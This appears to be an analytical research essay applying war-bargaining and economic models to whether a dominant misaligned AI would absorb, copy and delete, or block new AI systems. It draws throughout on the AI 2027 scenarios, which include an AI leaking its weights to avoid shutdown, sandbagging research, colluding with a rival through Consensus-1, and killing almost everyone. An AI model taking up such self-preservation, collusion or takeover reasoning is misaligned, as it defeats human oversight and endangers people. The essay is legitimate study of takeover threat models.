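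A leading AI would presumably be a far better investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But the hidden behaviours in this test were narrow and deliberately implanted, which may make them easier to find than goals that develop throughout training. A new AI worth absorbing would also be more complicated than the models Sheshadri and colleagues examined.

Changing a model was easier than investigating it. All 56 models showed their new behaviour more strongly than the original model did. But retraining can also have unplanned effects. When Hao and Ho trained models to identify with their whole family of models, the models became 17 to 35 percentage points less likely to reject changes to their weights, goals, preferences or running process. A leading AI might welcome that in a new system it had absorbed. However, the same models became 27 percentage points more likely to reject a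 proposal to retire the family.

Hao and Ho had screened the training dialogues to remove every preference and intention, and had a second AI check them. Controlling a model's training data is therefore not enough to know how the model will behave. This is a problem for Dai's argument that two AIs could verify a joint successor while building it. If the two AIs trained the successor as developers train models today, they would have to investigate it afterwards, much as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Each would also have reason to watch the other while they built it. When Hao and Ho gave models control over a successor, those trained to see themselves as something that can exist in several places at once tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

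## Whether a leading AI would absorb new systems or block them

The argument that a leading AI would absorb newcomers instead of blocking them rests on four premises:

- A newcomer has something that the leading AI wants and lacks.
- Taking the newcomer in costs less than preventing or destroying it.
- Each side can count on the other to keep to a deal.
- Absorbing one newcomer does not lead people to build more.

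Any one of these could be true, but they are hard to satisfy together, because a newcomer weak enough to absorb safely is usually also easy to block, and one strong enough to insist on a share of power is dangerous to leave running. A leading AI therefore seems more likely to take a newcomer's abilities than to keep the newcomer itself. If it shares power at all, it will probably do so with a rival it noticed too late to stop.

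### What a newcomer is worth

If an AI pursues its goals as a firm pursues profit, two AIs with different goals have no common unit for measuring their gains, so the examples below count the resources each one controls. The examples also assume that both AIs are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a 50% chance of 100 units of resources the same as a certain 50.

The efficiency effect works differently for AIs competing for resources. Competition between firms reduces their combined profit largely by lowering prices, while two competing AIs lose the resources they use to fight and guard against each other. If they could coexist without those losses, their shares would add up to the whole, and the leading AI could not gain by compensating the newcomer for giving up its share. It could still gain by taking that share. A leading AI therefore has reason to buy out a rival mainly when it expects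 a conflict that would use up a lot of resources.

A newcomer may also have little worth absorbing, even if it could threaten the leading AI. For example, an exact copy of the leading AI with a different goal would be a serious rival but would have no abilities that the leading AI lacked.

An incumbent company may shelve a project because finishing it costs too much, but a leading AI that can easily copy a newcomer's useful abilities has little reason to waste them. Once it has copied them, it also has little reason to keep the newcomer. Copying also makes the newcomer harder to delete completely, because a newcomer that expects deletion can hide copies of itself elsewhere.

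The replacement effect gives firms a reason to hold back new products. An AI that cares only about its goal has no such reason. It would let a better system take over its work if that system had the same goal.

A leading AI could still hold back if it doubted that a new system would share its goals. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose misaligned AI, Agent-4, designs a more powerful successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In a published response, Gatlen thinks Agent-4 would be reluctant to make itself obsolete so soon, and might secretly do worse research than it could while it worked on controlling its successor. Relying on intuition, Gatlen gives Agent-4 a 7.4% chance of solving that problem within the month the story allows.

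Suppose the leading AI can achieve 60 units of its goal by itself, and a better system would achieve 90 if it shared that goal and none if it didn't. The leading AI would gain on average from handing over to the better system only if the chance of a shared goal were above 60/90, or two-thirds. A firm that brings in a new product is sure to lose some of its old sales, but the AI faces only the risk that the new system has a different goal, and better ways of inspecting the system would reduce that risk. The leading AI would be just as unsure about the goal of a newcomer it had absorbed and retrained.

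### The price of a deal

Two AIs with no court above them are in much the same position as two states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. In his example, two people can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting would leave each with $30 on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

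Suppose now that the resources in dispute between a leading AI and a newcomer are worth 100. The leading AI would win a conflict with probability 0.95, and fighting would cost it 6 and the newcomer 4. Fighting is then worth

to the leading AI: 0.95 × 100 − 6 = 89

to the newcomer: 0.05 × 100 − 4 = 1.

These add up to 90, so an agreement that avoids the conflict leaves 10 to divide. If the two split this equally, the leading AI gets 94 and the newcomer gets 6, each 5 more than it would get by fighting.

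But the leading AI may have had an earlier chance to prevent anyone from building the newcomer. Suppose prevention would have used up 2 units and left it with 98. Absorption is then better for the leading AI only if it gets more than 9 of the 10 units that the agreement saves, or over 90%. If the newcomer also contributes something worth 5 units, which a fight would destroy, there are 15 units to divide and the leading AI needs more than 60% of them.

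| Value the newcomer adds | Amount to divide | Share the leading AI needs to match prevention | What the leading AI gets from an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% | 94 |
| 5 | 15 | 60% | 96.5 |
| 8 | 18 | 50% | 98 |
| 20 | 30 | 30% | 104 |

With an equal split, the newcomer has to add more than 8 before the leading AI is better off than if no one had built it. The usual proposal for a values handshake, which sets each side's weight to its chance of winning, makes little difference. If the merged successor divided the resources 95 to 5, the leading AI would get 95, still less than 98.

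These results depend heavily on how much the leading AI would have to give up to prevent newcomers. If it gave up 12 instead of 2, it would keep 88, and any deal that both sides preferred to fighting would be better for it than prevention. In practice, prevention would include watching everyone who might build a newcomer, for as long as they could do so. Soares and Christiano disagree about how much the leading AI would have to give up for prevention.

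Prevention also has to happen before the newcomer can fight back. If the leading AI discovers it later than that, it must choose between a conflict worth 89 and a deal worth between 89 and 99, and absorption looks much better. So the same AI with the same goals might block newcomers it detects early and bargain with those it detects late.

An option between the two may be better. Suppose the leading AI waits until developers have trained the newcomer, then acts before the newcomer can defend itself. It uses 1 unit to copy an ability worth 5 and 2 units to delete the newcomer. This leaves it with 102 units, more than it would have after prevention. A deal with a stronger newcomer would leave it with more only if it got over 87% of the 15 units to be divided. An AI that was confident of catching every newcomer in time might therefore let people build them, then take whatever was useful from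 them.

A deal can fail even when both sides would gain from it, because they may disagree about who would win a fight. If the newcomer believes its chance is 20%, it expects 16 from fighting, while the leading AI still expects 89. Together they would demand at least 105, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct Russia's estimate, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A newcomer would have a similar problem, because demonstrating its abilities might help the leading AI copy them or defend against them.

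### When a promise cannot bind

Even if the two AIs agree about their present strength, they also have to consider what happens when it changes. Suppose that the newcomer will keep improving if left alone, and that its chance of winning a conflict will rise from 5% to 30%. It could then expect 0.30 × 100 − 4 = 26 from fighting, so it would accept no less than 26 in any later settlement. The most that the leading AI could keep is

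100 − 26 = 74.

Attacking now is worth 89 to the leading AI, so it attacks now. The newcomer would gladly promise to keep accepting 6, but the leading AI knows that the newcomer would do better by asking for more once it was stronger. A promise therefore helps only if something forces the newcomer to keep it.

Fearon explains many preventive wars in this way. The declining side fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Neither side has to be mistaken about the other's intentions. A newcomer with modest and well-known goals could still provoke an attack if nothing stopped it from asking for more later.

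*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for fighting. If both sides care enough about the future, they fight when the shift in power is larger than the amount an agreement would save. In the example, the newcomer's position improves from 1 to 26, a shift of 25, while an agreement saves only 10. If the newcomer's chance rose only to 15%, the shift would be 10, and the leading AI would get 89 whether it fought now or made a deal. Below 15%, a peaceful deal is possible without any binding promise.

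A first-strike advantage has the same effect, as Fearon and Powell show. Suppose the leading AI would win 99% of the time if it attacked first but only 85% of the time if the newcomer did. It would need at least 99 − 6 = 93 to leave the newcomer alone, and the newcomer would need at least 15 − 4 = 11 to leave it alone. These demands add up to 104, more than the 100 available. Repeated dealings would not solve the problem, because a side that has lost everything cannot retaliate in the next round. The first mover might have a large advantage in a conflict between AIs, for instance if it could disable the other's datacentres before the other noticed.

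Powell gives another reason to fight, which applies even if no one is growing stronger. Keeping an opponent in check takes resources every year, while eliminating it takes a large amount once. Powell quotes President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war". A leading AI that keeps a newcomer as a subordinate must keep supervising it. If the AI gets 94 from the deal and supervision uses up more than 5 over the whole period, it would have done better to fight at the start.

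A leading AI that deletes one newcomer still has to watch for the next. Absorption is at a disadvantage only if guarding a subordinate takes more effort than watching for new systems.

### Commitments that both sides can check

If the newcomer could bind itself permanently to a share of 6, the leading AI would get 94 and have no reason to attack. AIs may be better than states at making such commitments, since each could in principle inspect the other's code or help build the mechanism that enforces the deal. Verifiable commitments would make a deal better than a conflict, but prevention would still be worth 98 to the leading AI. If it could have blocked the newcomer with little effort, it would prefer that to a deal, unless the newcomer brought something valuable.

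A newcomer could also limit its own growth. Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to give away some sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. In the example, the newcomer could hand over enough chips to keep its chance of winning below 15%.

A newcomer that has given up its means of defence has to rely on the leading AI to keep paying it. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that also makes its owner stronger. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight. Instead, one state repeatedly demands just enough to leave the other indifferent between fighting and giving way. Applied to AIs, this would mean that the newcomer gave up its position bit by bit and was absorbed peacefully.

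Sudden jumps in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. In Powell's version of the model, if both sides are patient enough, a jump in the chance of winning is sure to cause a war when it is at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the resources that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a tenth of the resources, this threshold is about 11 percentage points. A newcomer could stay below it by transferring its chips one datacentre at a time, but it could hardly transfer its weights gradually, because whoever gets a full copy gets everything at once.

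### While the law still applies

The example so far has assumed that nobody can punish the leading AI, but human governments may be able to, at least for a while. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) begins with this case. A misaligned AI wants zinc that belongs to humans, and it can either buy or steal it. If the humans lose less by punishing a theft than by ignoring it, they will punish it. The AI expects this and buys the zinc, even though it doesn't care about human welfare.

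An AI in this position would have to treat new AI systems much as a company treats startups. It could advise its own developer to buy a rival developer, license its technology or hire its staff, whereas destroying the rival's datacentre would risk a shutdown. Courts would enforce the contract and the payment would go to the new system's developers, but the system itself would have no say in the sale.

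Absorbing a developer can amount to blocking its AI. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, NeuroMorph merges with another American company that has also fallen behind OpenBrain. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the combined company and its chief executive becomes president, but the combined company keeps only the other firm's AI, Elara-3, as its flagship.

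Kokotajlo and colleagues describe something similar in one of *AI 2027*'s two endings. The US president uses emergency powers to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders and many of their staff get positions in the new structure. Both cases are fiction, but they follow the ordinary logic of a merger, in which the buyer has little use for two competing products.

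Once human law no longer constrains the leading AI, it has no need to pay the newcomer's developers. If it pays anyone, it will pay a newcomer that could otherwise harm it. Deals made while the law still applied may not hold. For example, if a developer sold its AI on condition that the buyer keep it running with its original goals, that condition would be worth little once no court could enforce it.

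The law might therefore encourage absorption only for a time. While blocking is illegal and purchases are legal, a leading AI has reason to acquire newcomers through companies. It can later reconsider whether to keep them, and by then it may have learned everything useful from them. But obeying the law would also give its rivals time to grow, and some might become strong enough to bargain for themselves.

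### Control of chips

A startup may enter a market to be bought, and a leading AI that rewarded newcomers could create a similar incentive. While the law still held, developers would build new systems for the money. Later, people might build an AI with their own values, hoping the leading AI would merge with it and give those values some weight.

Even one imitator can make a profitable deal worse for the leading AI than prevention. Suppose a newcomer adds 10 and the two AIs split the gain equally. The leading AI gets 99, slightly more than the 98 it would have had from prevention. If the deal attracts a second newcomer of the same strength that adds nothing new, an equal split with it would reduce the leading AI's total to about 93.

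Modern AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips, so an AI that controlled the supply could stop most imitators. This supports the premise that absorbing one newcomer won't attract others. But the AI could also have used that control to block the first newcomer with little effort, which undermines the premise that absorption is easier than blocking.

Absorbing a newcomer makes the most sense when the leading AI does not yet have this control and the newcomer holds a large share of the chips. The leading AI could then join forces with the few rivals that have significant hardware to prevent anyone else from building another AI that could compete with them.

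Control might also be slow and incomplete. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs estimate that making enough chips that run only an approved system would take nearly a year. Until then, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They hope that no more than 5% of computing power stays hidden. If AI developers learn to build strong systems with less hardware, even a small hidden supply could be enough for a newcomer.

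### Consensus-1

Both scenarios describe powerful AIs that prefer a deal to a fight, and both include a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, America's Agent-5 and China's DeepCent-2 each control a military build-up. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which Consensus-1 will replace them both. Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, though the public expects it to serve the two countries. In 2030 it kills almost everyone.

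This is close to the merger that Dai described, even though Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the AIs wanted to avoid having to fight each other. DeepCent-2 has weapons, chips and a government's support, so Agent-5 has already missed the chance to block it easily.

In the other ending, the American AI, Safer-4, really does serve its developers. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs do not trust each other at all, so they design Consensus-1 to enforce their agreement, which makes it more like a court than a merged successor. They also design hardware that can run nothing but Consensus-1. Both countries then replace their chips gradually, on similar schedules, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. This gradual approach closely follows Powell's analysis because it avoids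 any sudden shift in power.

The 2026 scenario also has an earlier case of absorption. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. The hackers give the weights to Deep-1, the AI that already runs most of the work at the Chinese company DeepCent. Deep-1 could have studied Agent-4 and then deleted it, but the two AIs instead combine hundreds of thousands of their copies in an arrangement the AI Futures Project likens to a "corporate merger". Neither can seize power alone, so each has reason to keep cooperating.

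Within weeks, Deep-1 learns so much from Agent-4 that it is nearly as capable. DeepCent then freezes Agent-4's copies, partly because it no longer needs them. Deep-1 does not make that decision, and the two AIs remain allies. But the episode shows how a newcomer can lose its value by teaching others what it knows.

The scenario ends with a deal among three AIs. Agent-4, which has escaped, and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, have gained influence over several countries' weapons. They estimate their chance of taking over the world at 10%. Elara-3, which serves the United States, nevertheless agrees to give Deep-2 half of the resources in space and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 keeps the remaining quarter and control of Earth.

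A 75% share is very large for a 10% chance. In Fearon's risk-neutral model, the most one side can get is its chance of winning plus the harm that fighting would do to the other side. If 10% is roughly the pair's chance of winning an all-out conflict, Elara-3's side would have to regard the harm from a war as equal to 65% of everything at stake. That might be reasonable for an AI that represents humans, since the war could kill a great many of them. The AI Futures Project says Elara-3 is averse both to the deaths and to the risk of losing everything. A leading AI that cared only about resources would concede far less.

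Gatlen doubts that the merger in *AI 2027* could work. The weaker AI would struggle to check whether the stronger one was deceiving it while they designed Consensus-1, much as a buyer struggles to judge a used car. To cover that risk, it might demand more than the stronger AI would accept. An AI's goals may also be too intertwined with the rest of the system to combine with another's. The work could also take so long that humans became suspicious or someone built a more capable system.

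These objections are strongest against the full merger and weaker against an enforcer. To build an enforcer, the AIs only need to specify who gets what, and they can keep their own goals. The weaker AI still has to check that the enforcer will uphold that division.

Gatlen suggests that the two AIs might draw lots instead. If a conflict had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control, they could agree to a draw with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent's AI and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5. This would double each AI's chance of survival without requiring them to merge their goals.

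But the loser has to accept the result, and Gatlen sees no obvious way to ensure that. In the earlier bargaining example, a draw with 95 to 5 odds would spare both sides a conflict. If the leading AI lost the draw and attacked anyway, the newcomer would have to win both the draw and the conflict. Its chance of ending up in control would be only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

Some doubts come from the scenarios' contributors. Kokotajlo finds the events of the 2026 scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic, and thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. The scenario's main author says it is hard to predict whether the final deal would hold or collapse into war, and chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model. One reader objected that the public and the US government would hardly react to the events that lead to the treaty. Without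 the treaty, the AIs could not hide their own agreement inside a public one.

The two scenarios are not independent evidence for absorption either. The later one reuses Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Its main author adopted it after other endings ran into problems, and could not say whether this reflected a real feature of the situation or a lack of imagination. The scenarios do describe in detail the conditions under which a deal might happen. In each, the AIs that get a share can already do serious damage. Everyone else is subject to restrictions on new AI development, so the same agreement absorbs a few strong rivals and blocks the weak ones.

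### Whether a dominant AI would take everything

Thompson argues that even an AI too powerful to punish might leave others a lot. If several strong AIs each controlled a different area, people could move their production away from the one that took the most. A newcomer might likewise get better terms if more than one powerful AI wanted it.

If there is only one such AI, it has what economists call an encompassing interest, because taking too much now leaves it less to take later. Let S be what the AI gets in the first period by taking everything, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in every period by taking only part, as a tax. If the next period counts for δ times as much as the present one, taxing is better when

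δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose that taking everything yields 100 at once and 10 in each later period, while taxing yields 40 in every period. Taxing is then better if the discount factor δ is above two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to prefer taxing.

Even an AI that deals with people only once cannot steal goods that they have not yet made. If people produce only what they need for themselves, the AI may have to pay them in advance to make more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if nobody can punish the AI, nobody can escape it, and it cares little about the future.

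Thompson writes about humans who produce things for an AI that has nothing to fear from them. A new AI system could produce more than humans, but it could also become dangerous. In the bargaining example, letting the newcomer's chance of winning rise to 30% reduces what the leading AI can keep from 89 to 74. The newcomer would have to add at least 15 to make up for that loss, and at least 24 to match what the leading AI could have had from prevention.

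A leading AI's patience could help or hurt the newcomer. A patient AI values the newcomer's future work more, but it also gives more weight to the possibility that the newcomer will become a rival. Thompson's model includes only the first effect. In Powell's model, patience makes an early attack more likely when power is shifting quickly.

The tax model also assumes that the AI gets less in later periods if it takes everything at the start. That may be wrong for an AI that can put the seized resources to good use. If taking everything yielded 100 at once and 50 in each later period, a tax of 40 per period would never be better, however patient the AI was. Thompson replies that the AI's computing power would have better uses than routine production, so it would gain by leaving that work to others. But the AI could build more computing power, perhaps with the land and energy those others were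 using.

A newcomer's threat to stop working is also weaker than a human population's. If the leading AI has a copy of the newcomer's weights, it can try to retrain that copy until it cooperates. A newcomer that has kept its weights secret has more bargaining power, because the leading AI needs its help to get the newcomer's future discoveries.

Thompson suggests that a dominant AI might gain by limiting its own power, as some rulers have done. If people believed that it would never take more than a fixed share, they would produce more. A new AI system with the same assurance would have more reason to share what it knew, but the assurance would need enforcement, like any other promise between the two systems.

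Gans, according to Thompson, gives another reason for restraint. An AI that tried to seize all resources would have to delegate work to other AIs it could not control, so it might not try. Thompson assumes instead that the AI is strong enough to control them. If Gans is right, the leading AI would have even less reason to absorb a newcomer with its own goals. It would do better to block the newcomer, or to leave it alone if blocking also required AIs it could not control.
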